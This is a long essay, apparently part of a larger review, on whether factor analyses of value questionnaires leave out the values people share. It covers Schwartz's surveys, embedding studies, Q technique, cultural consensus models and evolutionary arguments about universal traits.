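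American students, for example, rated benevolence first, at 4.70, and power last, at 2.67, like students almost everywhere. Schwartz and Bardi think it more informative to compare them with the average for students worldwide. By that standard, the Americans rated achievement and hedonism unusually high and universalism unusually low, at 1.7 standard deviations below the norm. This comparison helps distinguish Americans from other people, but someone who read only the comparison might not guess that these students cared most about being honest, helpful and loyal.

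The 78% also depends on where one starts measuring. It measures how far each type lies from the mean of all ten and ignores how high that mean is. If one measures from zero, the point on the scale for "not important", the shared part rises to about 99%, most of which reflects the single fact that people give the listed values a rating of around 4. (Schwartz and Bardi shifted every sample to an average of 4.00 to remove national habits in using the scale, but that figure was close to the real average.)

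### People within a country agree much less

A nation's average doesn't show how much its people disagree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, measured this disagreement with the Schwartz Value Survey (41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries), the portrait questionnaire (42,359 people in 19 European countries), and the World Values Survey (84,887 people in 62 countries). They found more consensus than disagreement between countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share and that distinguishes them from other cultures.

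Later papers give different figures for how much of the variance in individuals' values comes from their country. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) puts it at 2–12% on average, while Smith and Bond give a range of 6–26% for the separate value types. The figures may differ partly because the first range is for averages and the second is for single types. In both summaries, at least 74% of the variance is between people who live in the same country.

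When country explains little of the variance, this shows only that national averages are close together compared with the spread of individuals around them. It is not evidence that people agree. If everyone answered the questionnaire at random, country would also explain almost none of the variance, yet any two people would agree only by chance.

Combining the two sets of results gives a rough estimate of how closely individuals follow the common ranking. If the variance between nations, 0.162, is 12% of the variance between individuals, then the variance between individuals is about 1.35. The common profile, whose variance is 0.563, would then account for about 29% of the variation in individuals' ratings, compared with 78% for nations. At the two ends of Smith and Bond's range, it would account for 17% or 47%. One person's ten scores would typically correlate with the common ranking at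 between .4 and .7. The estimate mixes different samples, and some of the variance within countries must be careless answering or other measurement error, which makes people look less alike than they are. Even so, the ranking that nations share closely is only a loose guide to what any one person values most.

Schwartz became cautious about treating national averages as values that a nation's people share. In a 2014 passage that Smith and Bond quote, he described a society's culture as something unobserved that is expressed in values, beliefs and practices but is not identical to them. Smith and Bond add that national scores do not depend on agreement among a nation's members.

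### A ranking of ten values takes 22 bits

The surveys support part of the reply to the disputed inference. Real people have shared priorities, and a factor analysis leaves them out. But the reply holds only if the shared content is also large, and the surveys provide no evidence that it is.

Ten value types can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so stating the common ranking to someone who knows the ten types takes at most 22 bits (2²² is 4,194,304). Stating the ten averages to one decimal place takes at most 64 bits. A respondent's complete answers to the 56 items, with nine options each, take at most 178 bits, compared with the roughly 1,138 bits shared by the invented population with the random key.

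The true figures are probably lower, because the answers follow patterns. If Schwartz and Bardi are right about the three needs of societies, a reader could work out much of the ranking from those needs.

The common profile is therefore large compared with the differences between nations, but it can be described briefly. A defender of the disputed inference could accept everything in the previous sections about lost averages and reply that, in the best-known survey of human values, those averages would take only a line or two to write down.

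### What "honest" and "loyal" mean in practice

Someone who ranks benevolence first will not know how to act on it if they cannot tell loyalty from obedience, or do not know when honesty requires telling a friend something unwelcome. If people share a large body of values, most of it must be knowledge of what the value words mean and how they apply to cases. Respondents need this knowledge to answer the questionnaire, which does not measure it.

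People can also agree on how important a value is but disagree about how it applies to particular cases. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which people in Turkey valued equality as much as people in other European countries but supported gender equality less strongly. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, while in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

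In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) found that national differences on some concrete questions are growing. They compared 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 using the World Values Survey, whose items differ from Schwartz's. The spread between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Schwartz and Bardi's samples date from 1988 to 1998, so their ranking might look different today. But two countries can also both put benevolence first and still disagree about how to bring up a child.

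To learn what people have in mind when they rate these words, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value mattered. They covered 23 of Schwartz's values, with roughly 35 people per value in each country. The answers varied so much that few examples came up in even half of the responses from one country. For protecting the environment, 62% of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of the Indians. For honesty, 58% of the British participants mentioned relationships. No example came up in half of the Indian responses for any value, but the researchers had trouble interpreting many of those responses and think limited English may have been the reason.

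A second experiment, with 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom, suggests that people share more than the words for values. Hanel and colleagues presented short examples, such as saving water, and asked which of six values each one promoted most. The Brazilians reliably matched 94 of 138 examples to the value the researchers had in mind, and the British matched 110 of 137. Both groups matched all six examples of loyalty. People could usually recognise an example even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

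There were striking exceptions, such as "living your own life and not following the crowd", for which 83% of the British students chose freedom and 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline, which lies on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. But both groups reliably picked the expected value for 86 examples. Picking one value out of six provides at most about 2.6 bits, so these matches contain up to 222 bits, ten times as much as the common ranking of the ten types. The matches cover only a few easy examples of 23 values, as judged by students in two countries.

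The 222 bits are an upper bound, and the true figure could be much lower because a short rule might predict many of the matches. The students also did not have to decide anything difficult, such as whether loyalty to a friend justifies a lie. The experiment shows that people in different countries share some knowledge of how value words apply. No ranking of the words contains this knowledge, and the experiment does not establish how long a full description of it would be.

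## Value factors found in phrases, texts and word meanings

Schwartz and his colleagues read widely before they wrote their list of values, but they still had to decide what belonged on it. Psychologists have been making such decisions for a century. Their lists differ, and it is hard to tell from a list alone which values its author left out. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* describes an early scheme by Münsterberg, with 24 values in eight groups, and a later one by Eduard Spranger, who thought that one of six orientations (theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political or religious) predominates in each person.

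The lexical approach instead takes its list of values from language. It assumes that people have words for whatever they often need to talk about, so a dictionary should give a more complete list than any theorist could produce from memory. Researchers collect the value words, ask people to rate them and look for factors in the ratings. Values that almost everyone holds, such as friendship, have a reasonable chance of being included because the dictionary has words for them too.

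The factors still depend on which words the researchers collect and how far they take the analysis. The psychologist Gerard Saucier studied dictionary words ending in "-ism", which mostly name beliefs and ideologies. Four factors previously found among college students also appeared in a sample from the wider community, but further analysis revealed a fifth, about equality. Wilkowski, DiMariano and Peck (2025) also found five dimensions, using a list of 359 value phrases.

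An earlier lexical study looked for goals that people generally consider undesirable. Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022), in *What is the “Opposite” of a Value?*, call these goals vices and summarise them as elitism, rebellion and disrepute. On a map of the kind Schwartz uses, these vices lay opposite inclusiveness, tradition and prominence. Two further studies, with 280 undergraduates and 261 people online, used Schwartz's own values. In these studies, universalism, tradition and self-enhancement lay opposite the three vices, not opposite other values.

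In Schwartz's circle of values, universalism lies opposite power. His questionnaires contain almost nothing that people reject, so the item furthest from equality has to be another that people generally approve of, such as authority. The arrangement changes when researchers add elitism to the list.

### Five factors from 4,648 values

*Exploring Universal Human Values with Large Language Models* describes a much larger search. The researchers used language models to extract 4,648 values from internet text, then filtered these by meaning down to 521 descriptors. They then used language models to score 10,995 people's tendency towards each descriptor, based on 392,843 passages those people had written. The scores yielded five factors, which the researchers call authenticity, well-being, actualization, relatedness and epistemic need (AWARE).

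Each step loses information. The first can find only values that people mention in writing, so it will tend to miss those they take for granted. The second drops 89% of the values found in the first. If it drops "faithfulness" because "loyalty" is already on the list, the factors will hardly change, but the list will no longer distinguish being faithful from being loyal.

The third step turns an average of 36 passages per person into 521 scores. If someone writes about lying to a dying parent, the passage might lower their honesty score and raise their kindness score, but the scores do not record why the lie seemed right. The factor analysis then subtracts the average score on each descriptor and replaces each person's 521 scores with five.

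Five factors can be the best short summary of 521 descriptors and still leave most of the variance unexplained. If researchers rescale each descriptor to a variance of 1, the total variance is 521. To explain half of it, each of the five factors would have to account for, on average, as much variance as about 52 descriptors.

Good evidence suggests that the five factors are more than an accident of one dataset. The structure closely matched a parallel one that the researchers validated with 2,300 people, and they report that it had robust predictive power in three cross-cultural surveys with 164,809 respondents. But a summary can predict well on average and still be a poor guide to a particular value. Suppose that people's ratings of "protecting the environment" load 0.6 on one of the five factors and zero on the rest. If the ratings and factor scores are normally distributed, then the person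 with the higher factor score in a randomly chosen pair will also give the higher rating about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if we guessed by tossing a coin.

Some of the correlation between values may also come from the language models used to score them. A model that treats "curiosity" and "knowledge" as nearly the same will tend to give the same passages high scores for both. The two scores will then correlate across people partly because of how the model represents the words, and only partly because curious people also care about knowledge. The comparison with human data makes it unlikely that this explains everything, but it could still explain a good deal, because researchers have found much of Schwartz's structure in language models without using any respondents.

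### A questionnaire without respondents

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses the 57-item portrait questionnaire that Schwartz and Cieciuch tested in 49 cultural groups. The questionnaire measures 19 values with three items each.

Pellert and colleagues fed the text of each survey item to a language model that produces embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In a survey, each item also has a list of numbers, the ratings that respondents gave it. The researchers replaced these ratings with the item's embedding, treating each number in it as one respondent's rating, and then carried out the usual analysis.

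At first this did not work well. The items are all short English sentences about what matters to somebody, so nearly all their embeddings were similar. Schwartz's theory requires negative correlations, for instance between conformity and self-direction, and raw embeddings rarely produce any. Pellert and colleagues therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each item's embedding, a method they call SQuID. On a separate personality questionnaire, SQuID widened the range of correlations from 0.23 to 0.92 with their best model.

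They then averaged the three embeddings for each of the 19 values and correlated every value with every other, which gave 171 pairs. Across these pairs, the correlations from the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with those from human respondents, so a straight line fitted to the embedding results explains 55% of the variance in the human ones. If we take two pairs of values at random and use the embeddings to guess which pair correlates more highly among people, we will be right about three times out of four.

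The 55% is a share of the variation among 171 correlations. It does not mean that embeddings explain 55% of the differences between people, or that 55% of the content of human values is shared.

Finally, the researchers drew a map of the 19 values and compared it with the map from human data. The orientation of such a map is arbitrary, so they rotated and rescaled one map to fit the other as closely as possible. They measured the match on each axis with a congruence coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. By convention, 0.85 to 0.94 counts as fair.

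| Embedding model | Match on first axis | Match on second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Jina | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Only one of the ten figures reaches the fair range, and the main results come from the best of the five models. That model's match is still far better than chance, since pairs of random configurations hardly ever fitted each other so well. Its map also has the circular order that Schwartz's theory predicts, with some differences, such as stimulation lying closer to hedonism than in the human data.

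Pellert and colleagues also report that the three items for each value correlate with one another slightly more strongly in the embeddings than in human answers (an average internal consistency of 0.77, against 0.70). This is fairly weak evidence, because the questionnaire's designers wrote the three items to express the same value, and a program that detects similar meanings ought to group them. The 171 correlations are a harder test because they compare different values.

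The model's training data may also have included the questionnaire, which is freely available online along with many descriptions of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they never told the models what they were looking for. But a model trained on many texts that describe conformity and self-direction as opposites could represent them that way without being told.

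Work on personality gives some support to the general finding. Pellert and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Cutler and Condon put personality adjectives such as "condescending" into a template sentence and analysed the resulting embeddings. They adequately recovered three of the five factors from a classic study of human ratings.

### Asking people what the words mean

Researchers can study what words mean to people indirectly, through embeddings, or by asking people directly. *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that used the second method, with 1,086 participants in the United Kingdom and Brazil.

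In the first study, 109 psychology students rated how similar 16 of Schwartz's values are, including wealth, equality, obedience and freedom. They rated each of the 120 possible pairs on a slider from 0 (completely different) to 100 (extremely similar), and did not rate the importance of any value. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair and turned the averages into a map with multidimensional scaling, the method behind Schwartz's own maps. It positions the values so that the order of the distances between them matches the order of their similarities as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called stress, was 0.14, and anything below 0.24 is acceptable for 16 items in two dimensions.

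Low stress means that a flat map can represent the judgments fairly well, but that map may differ from Schwartz's. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues therefore rotated their maps to fit his, much as Pellert and colleagues did later. Across the seven studies, they found broad agreement with Schwartz's model, both in comparisons between participants and within participants.

Some of the studies are weaker evidence than others because their tasks build in part of the structure they are meant to test. In one, participants had to position the values along Schwartz's two dimensions, and in others they compared the values with his ten types or his four broad groups. When people sort all the values into piles or arrange them freely in space, their answers have more room to contradict the theory.

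An earlier study, published in 2007 by Pakizeh and colleagues and cited by Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues, points the other way. It compared how similar people considered two values in meaning with how far apart they rated them in importance. The correlation was −0.26, so similarity of meaning explained only about 7% of the variation in the gaps. Someone may see wealth and social power as closely related and still want only wealth. But a gap in importance is not the same as a correlation across people. If everyone rated wealth exactly two points above social power, the gap would be large and the correlation would be perfect.

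### How shared meanings get into the factors

Given these findings, the reply that whatever everyone shares drops out of a factor analysis needs correcting. Embeddings and judgments of meaning reproduce much of the pattern in people's survey answers, even though neither method uses information about how respondents differ in how much they care about a value.

The most likely explanation is that shared meanings help determine which answers go together. Nearly everyone understands "obedient" and "polite" as related to meeting other people's expectations, so people who care more about meeting expectations tend to rate both higher. These differences between people produce the correlation, but it would not exist if each respondent understood the words in their own way.

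The invented population with the random key also had shared content of this kind. Covariances leave out shared averages but reflect shared rules about which answers rise and fall together, so the key disappeared, but the covariance matrix still clearly showed which 20 statements varied.

It is less certain how much of the trace in Schwartz's data comes from meaning. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people who write about tradition may often write about obedience because they value both. An embedding could then reflect differences between people as well as word meanings. The students who judged similarity directly might also have thought of the kind of person who holds both values. Meaning and motive can differ. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues give the example of a doctor who earns money by saving lives and may come to see wealth as similar to helpfulness, even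 while recognising that the two often conflict.

The 45% of the variance that the embeddings do not explain is also hard to interpret. Pellert and colleagues suggest that it could come from real differences between what surveys and embeddings measure, noise in the human answers, or biases in the models' training text. Random sampling error can hardly account for much of it, because the human correlations are based on more than 50,000 respondents.

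A factor analysis of survey answers has to leave out values that every respondent rates the same, because it uses only the differences between respondents. An embedding model, or a student with a slider, can compare those values. But the model and the student still measure similarity, which is a poor guide to how much there is to describe.

### Why similarity does not measure content

Suppose that the meaning of a value word is a list of verdicts on whether the word applies to each of a number of cases. In a simple language, "loyal" and "honest" each have verdicts on ten cases, five of them yes and five no, and the two words get the same verdict on eight of the ten. If we write yes as +1 and no as −1, the correlation between the words is

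*8/10 − 2/10 = 0.6*.

In a richer language, each word has verdicts on 10,000 cases. Half of them are again yes, and the two words agree on 8,000 cases, so the correlation is again 0.6. If the verdicts follow no rule, writing out the verdicts for both words takes about 13 bits in the simple language and about 17,200 in the richer one. If the richer language's verdicts follow a short rule, they might take only a few dozen bits, and the correlation could still be 0.6.

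After the first step, both methods work from similarities like this one. Multidimensional scaling turns them into a map, and a factor analysis would turn them into loadings. Neither result shows whether a word has ten applications or 10,000. Similarly, the distances between 19 places are enough to draw a map of them, but the map would look the same whether the places were villages or capital cities.

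Researchers choose how many dimensions multidimensional scaling produces, so a flat map does not show that the meanings are two-dimensional. Pellert and colleagues chose two dimensions, as is usual with Schwartz's values.

The 171 correlations set a lower limit on the description length of the meanings, since anyone who had the meanings in full could calculate the correlations from them. But that limit is at most about 1,300 bits, which is enough to write all 171 correlations to two decimal places. The embedding model provides an upper limit for whatever it encodes about the 57 items. Its 7.11 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to about 114 billion bits, most of which presumably encode things other than values, such as spelling and geography.

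## Factor analysis of people instead of items

Factor analysts usually compare the items in a survey, but they can also compare the people. For each pair of people, they calculate how closely one person's ratings follow the other's across the items. Unlike correlations between items, these correlations depend on the items' average ratings. If nearly everyone rates honesty high and wealth low, that shared pattern tends to raise the correlation between any two people.

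The psychologist William Stephenson (1935), in *Technique of Factor Analysis*, a short letter to *Nature*, proposed this inversion, which became known as Q technique. It has a dramatic effect in the invented population with the coin-toss key. Two people with opposite traits give the same answer to 980 of the 1,000 statements. The mean product of their ratings is 0.98, and each person's ratings have a variance of about 1.02, so the two people correlate at

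*0.98 / 1.02 ≈ 0.96*.

Two people with the same trait correlate at 1. A factor analysis of the correlations between people finds one factor, the key, on which everybody has a high positive loading. It explains 98% of the variance. A second factor separates the two halves of the population and explains the other 2%.

A year later Stephenson (1936), in *The Foundations of Psychometry*, illustrated the difference with body measurements. If we take 100 measurements of each of a number of people, such as height, arm length and finger length, any two people will correlate almost perfectly, because everyone's legs are longer than their nose. Stephenson therefore expected a general factor. He added that if this common pattern is the only thing people share, then expressing each measurement relative to the person's own body and correlating the measurements across people should produce no factors.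 This is very close to the reply to the disputed inference, although Stephenson was writing about bodies and had no data. He also complained that the usual method seems to pile severed heads, arms and legs into separate heaps, from which nobody can reassemble a person.

Comparing people only makes sense if all the items use the same scale. *An Historical Note* recounts that the statistician Godfrey Thomson also had the idea of comparing people in 1935, but was pessimistic about it because scores on different tests may have no common unit. Stephenson avoided the problem by having people score the items themselves, for instance by rating how much they liked each picture in a set. Value questionnaires also use a single scale, since they ask respondents how important each item is to them.

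Correlations between people also leave out each person's average rating, so they miss any approval that people give equally to every item. If the key is +1 for all 1,000 statements, two people with opposite traits correlate at −1, even though they agree on 980 statements. Wording alone can cause this, because rewriting every statement that people reject as one that they accept turns the coin-toss key into the constant one. Schwartz's questionnaires list almost nothing that people reject, so correlating respondents shows their common ranking of values but not their general approval of the whole list. By the earlier rough estimate for his ten value types, two people from different countries would correlate at only about 0.3.

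### Agreement as evidence of a shared answer key

When an anthropologist asks members of a community which plants are edible or which diseases are contagious, their answers may conflict. The anthropologist knows neither the community's accepted answers nor which informants know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among informants.

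Their model makes three assumptions. First, one answer key applies to everybody. Second, informants answer independently, so they agree only because they know the key or happen to guess alike. Third, each informant *i* has a competence *Dᵢ*, the probability of knowing the answer, which is the same for every question. An informant who does not know the answer picks one of the *L* options at random.

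Two informants both know an answer with probability *DᵢDⱼ*, and then they must agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and a guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/*L*. So

*probability of agreement = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L*.

Rearranging this removes the effect of guessing:

*DᵢDⱼ = (L × probability of agreement − 1) / (L − 1)*.

Suppose that two informants agree on 78% of a set of true-or-false questions. Their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56. The first informant's corrected agreement with a third is 0.48, and the second's is 0.42. The square of the first informant's competence is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the competence is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for the second informant and 0.6 for the third, without using the correct answers. This is the arithmetic that produced the loadings of wealth, authority and admiration, with people in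 place of items and competence in place of loading.

With more than three informants there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and his co-authors use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that fit best. They can also use it to test whether everyone draws on one key. If they do, one factor should account for all the agreement apart from sampling error, and everyone should load positively on it. In practice, they look at the eigenvalues, which measure how much of the agreement each factor accounts for. The first should be several times as large as the second, and the rest should be small and decline slowly.

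In a test of the method, 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96, and every student had a positive loading on the first factor. The students' competences estimated only from their agreement with each other correlated at .93 with those calculated from the correct answers.

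To recover the answer key, Romney and colleagues treated each informant's answer as a weighted vote, with "true" and "false" counting in opposite directions. The weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*), so a competence of 0.8 gives a weight of 2.2 and a competence of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.4. If the more competent informant says "true" and the other says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is 86%. The 41 students' weighted votes gave the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong. The method therefore recovers what a group believes, whether or not it is true, which makes it suitable for studying shared values.

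The test can also fail. In a town in Guatemala, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they required hot or cold medicines. Many anthropologists had considered the distinction between hot and cold a cultural belief of the same kind as contagion.

| | Contagion | Hot or cold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance, first factor | 69% | 23% |
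| Share of variance, second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Mean correlation between two informants | .69 | .13 |
| Informants with negative loadings on the first factor | none | 11 |

The informants evidently shared an answer key for contagion, and all 24 agreed about nine of the diseases. Their answers about hot and cold showed no sign of a shared key. Romney and his co-authors then analyzed only the 12 people with positive loadings, in case there were two separate traditions, but still found no single factor.

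They noticed that agreement means opposite things in anthropology and psychology. If every informant knew every answer, the test would be useless to a psychologist but would give an anthropologist a perfect record of the culture.

Romney and colleagues intended the model for shared beliefs and wrote that "preference" data would need other models, so applying it to values takes some care. It also models categorical answers, such as true or false, rather than ratings, although *Cultural consensus theory* describes an informal version that yields similar information with fewer assumptions. The hardest assumption to defend is probably independence. If people call honesty important because they want to look good, they will agree for a reason other than what they value, and a strong first factor would not reveal this. Knowledge and values can overlap, though. Romney and colleagues mention a study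 that used people's closeness to the consensus on how to discipline children to predict whether their families used corporal punishment.

### Why personality researchers remove the average profile

Personality psychologists often compare people's profiles across a list of traits, for instance to find out whether married couples are alike. Suppose that husbands' and wives' profiles correlate at 0.5, but that pairing the same people with strangers gives a correlation of 0.4. Most people describe themselves as more honest than cruel, so any two profiles are similar, and very little of the 0.5 is specific to married couples.

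Lee Cronbach raised a version of this problem in 1955, in a critique of research on how well people judge one another. A judge can predict a stranger's answers fairly accurately by knowing how the average person answers, without understanding anything about the stranger. Michael Furr's 2008 framework for comparing profiles therefore separates the similarity two people have because both resemble the average person from the similarity in how they differ from the average. To measure this second kind, called distinctive similarity, researchers subtract the average profile from each person's profile before correlating the two. One of the procedures Stephenson described in 1936 does much the same by first standardising every item across people. In his example, this removes the average difference in length between noses and legs.

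Removing the average makes sense if the question is whether spouses are unusually alike. It also deletes the shared content again:

| Analysis of the invented population | Factors |
|---|---|
| Statements compared across people | the trait (100%) |
| People compared across statements | the key (98%) and the trait (2%) |
| People compared after subtracting the average ratings | the trait (100%) |

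So a study that correlates people may not describe what they have in common. Two people with opposite traits correlate at 0.96 before the subtraction and at −1 after it.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Researchers can study whole societies instead of individual informants. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property.

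They searched a large archive of ethnographies for 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Of these paragraphs, 761 indicated whether people considered one or more of the seven behaviours good or bad, giving 962 observations. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of them. The exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

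This is good evidence against the view that moral rules vary without limit, but the coding has some weaknesses. Curry and Mullins coded all the paragraphs themselves and selected 1,426 as relevant. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, saw only this selection. The two sets of codes had a kappa of .58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fairness, kappa was .14, mostly because the third coder counted sharing in general. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion. Curry and colleagues reply that the coders disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval, and that no coder saw disapproval where another saw approval, so different coding would hardly change the main result.

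Approval was also partly built into the categories, which is more troubling. Under the instructions, the words "family loyalty" alone counted as a sign of approval, and the examples of helping family include being a loving mother. A society that disapproved of that would be surprising. The archive also had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven behaviours in the average society, so about 37% of the 420 combinations of society and behaviour are blank. Curry and colleagues say they would have noticed any explicit indifference and found none, but an ethnographer may not write about a rule that people do not have.

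Neither kind of factor analysis could be applied to this result. Wherever there is evidence, the verdict is "good", so the verdicts don't vary across behaviours or societies. Correlations between behaviours and between societies are therefore undefined, despite nearly perfect agreement.

The shared key in this study is also tiny, since seven verdicts of good or bad take only seven bits. Knowing them would not settle what to do when two of the behaviours conflict, and the archive contained 18 further examples of such conflicts, nine of them between helping family and helping one's group. The instructions also leave open who is entitled to cooperation, since not stealing "from your group at least" counts as respect for property. If people share detailed answers to such questions, those answers would add far more than seven bits, but Curry and colleagues did not try to count them.

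### Sorting 140 moral statements

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used Q technique to compare people with language models. They gave 35 people from 22 countries 140 moral statements, many of them fairly specific, such as that adults should have the right to refuse medical treatment. Participants sorted the statements into nine columns, from −4 to +4, by how much each deserved priority as a general moral principle. Each column had a fixed number of places, with eight in each end column and 28 in the middle one.

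The researchers correlated the 35 people with one another and kept three factors, which they called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. Twenty-two people belonged most clearly to the first, eight to the second and five to the third. For each factor, the researchers worked out how a typical person would sort the statements. Leaving out any one participant barely changed these typical sorts, but the interpretations of the factors look doubtful. For example, the typical sort for Liberty & Accountability puts the statement that governments should not tightly control information in the bottom column.

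The moralities described by the three factors may still have something in common. The typical sorts correlate weakly with one another (0.10, 0.35 and −0.02), but Zheng and colleagues rotated the factors with Varimax, a standard procedure that keeps factors uncorrelated and can split a shared ordering between them. They report neither the eigenvalues nor the correlations between participants, so their results do not show how much the 35 people agreed.

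The fixed columns also hide any general approval. Every participant had to put 56 statements below zero, including eight in a column labelled "extremely unacceptable". Somebody who agreed with all 140 statements had no way to show it. Under these rules, it takes at most about 404 bits to specify a complete sort, or any ordering that the participants share.

The 12 language models, from four companies, ranked the same statements ten times at each of two settings, one of which made their answers more random. To describe how a model organises its values, Zheng and colleagues looked for the main patterns of variation across its ten rankings and compared these with the human factors. This failed for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B because they gave the same ranking every time. The method cannot measure structure in a model whose order of priorities is completely stable, so Zheng and colleagues report these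 scores as undefined rather than low.

The researchers also compared each model's average ranking directly with the three human factors, which does not require any variation. The highest correlation for any model at either setting was .33. The low correlations do not necessarily mean that the models have alien values, because the rankings were sensitive to the prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its new and original average rankings was only .10 at one setting and .30 at the other.

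### Twenty answers or twenty thousand

Comparing people can reveal that they share an answer key, which comparing items cannot, but the strength of the evidence for a key does not indicate its length. Suppose ten informants each have a competence of 0.7. Any two of them should have a corrected agreement of 0.49, the product of their competences, whether the fieldworker asks 20 questions or 20,000. The first factor is therefore equally dominant in both cases, apart from sampling error. With 20 true-or-false questions, chance makes the agreement between two informants vary by about 0.2 around its expected value, and with 20,000 by less than 0.01. The longer questionnaire gives a more precise result, but only because it has more questions, and the fieldworker already knew how many it had. The key takes at most 20 bits in the first case and at most 20,000 in the second, or far fewer if the answers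 follow a rule.

The consensus method still has an advantage over a list of factors, since it produces the answer key, one answer at a time. Anyone who has the key can look for patterns in it and try to write a shorter description. A long key does not require many informants. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any given true-or-false question correctly, with 99% confidence. But a longer key does require more questions, and somebody has to think of them all.

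To give a sense of how much people might share, Romney and colleagues quote the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade, who pointed out that learning ten million chunks of information by the age of twenty would mean learning more than one every waking minute. This gives an upper limit for what one person can learn from their culture, including its grammar, recipes and rules for dividing an inheritance. Knowledge about values could be a small part of that. The limit does not apply to anything people are born with or develop without learning.

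## Evolved traits that everyone shares

D'Andrade's limit covers only what people learn, not what they are born with. Tooby and Cosmides argue from how genes spread that the most complicated inborn traits are common to everyone. How much there is to describe in those traits is a separate question, and the estimates are very rough.

### Why complicated machinery has to be common

Tooby and Cosmides compare a complex organ or mental mechanism to a car engine because both have many parts that depend on one another. The colour of the radiator hose can vary freely, and a part can be slightly better or worse than usual, but a radically different part stops the engine unless the other parts change to match. Building such a biological system takes hundreds or thousands of genes, which must all be present in the same individual.

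When people have different genes, sexual reproduction can easily break up a combination that worked in a parent, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Suppose the genes for building a womb existed only in women and the genes for male organs only in men. Their children would inherit a random mixture and probably have no complete set of either. In reality, almost all of these genes are present in both sexes, and a single gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch that determines which set is active.

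Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, puts numbers on the argument. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes and 10% of people have each one, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is

*0.1⁶ = 0.000001*,

or one in a million. Since hardly anyone benefits, natural selection hardly favours any of the six genes. Even common genes run into this problem if an adaptation needs enough of them. If it needs 1,000 genes and 99% of people have each one, only about one person in 23,000 has the full set. For 90% of people to have the full set, about 99.99% would need to have each gene.

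Complex adaptations can still evolve one gene at a time. Gene A spreads to nearly everyone because it is useful by itself. Gene B, which works only with A, is then useful to almost anyone who has it, so it spreads too, and so on. At any time, a few genes are still spreading, while far more are already universal.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that A does not have to be nearly universal before B can spread. If 20% of people have A, B keeps a fifth of its advantage, which may be enough as long as B does no harm without A. The objection is right for two genes. But in the six-gene example, each gene helps only the one person in 100,000 who has the other five. An advantage of 10% shrinks to 0.0001%, which chance would outweigh in all but an enormous population. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong for adaptations with many interdependent parts and weak for traits that need only two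 or three genes.

Tooby and Cosmides think people differ genetically as much as they do mainly because of parasites. Parasites adapt to the most common proteins of their hosts, which gives an advantage to anyone with rare ones. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses built from the same floor plan in wood, brick and stone. Termites in the wooden house cannot move into the others, but the rooms are identical in all three. Protein differences also affect the mind as a side effect, for example by making a mechanism a little easier to activate. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expect most inherited psychological differences to be differences of degree within a common design.

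### Settings of a shared mechanism

Suppose everybody has the same complex mechanism for regulating aggression, but some people have a lower threshold for anger than others for genetic reasons. The threshold is then heritable, while the mechanism has a heritability of zero. If a questionnaire asks people how easily they lose their temper, their answers will reflect the threshold. Five or six bits might be enough to specify a person's threshold, but they would not describe what counts as a provocation or what an angry person does about it.

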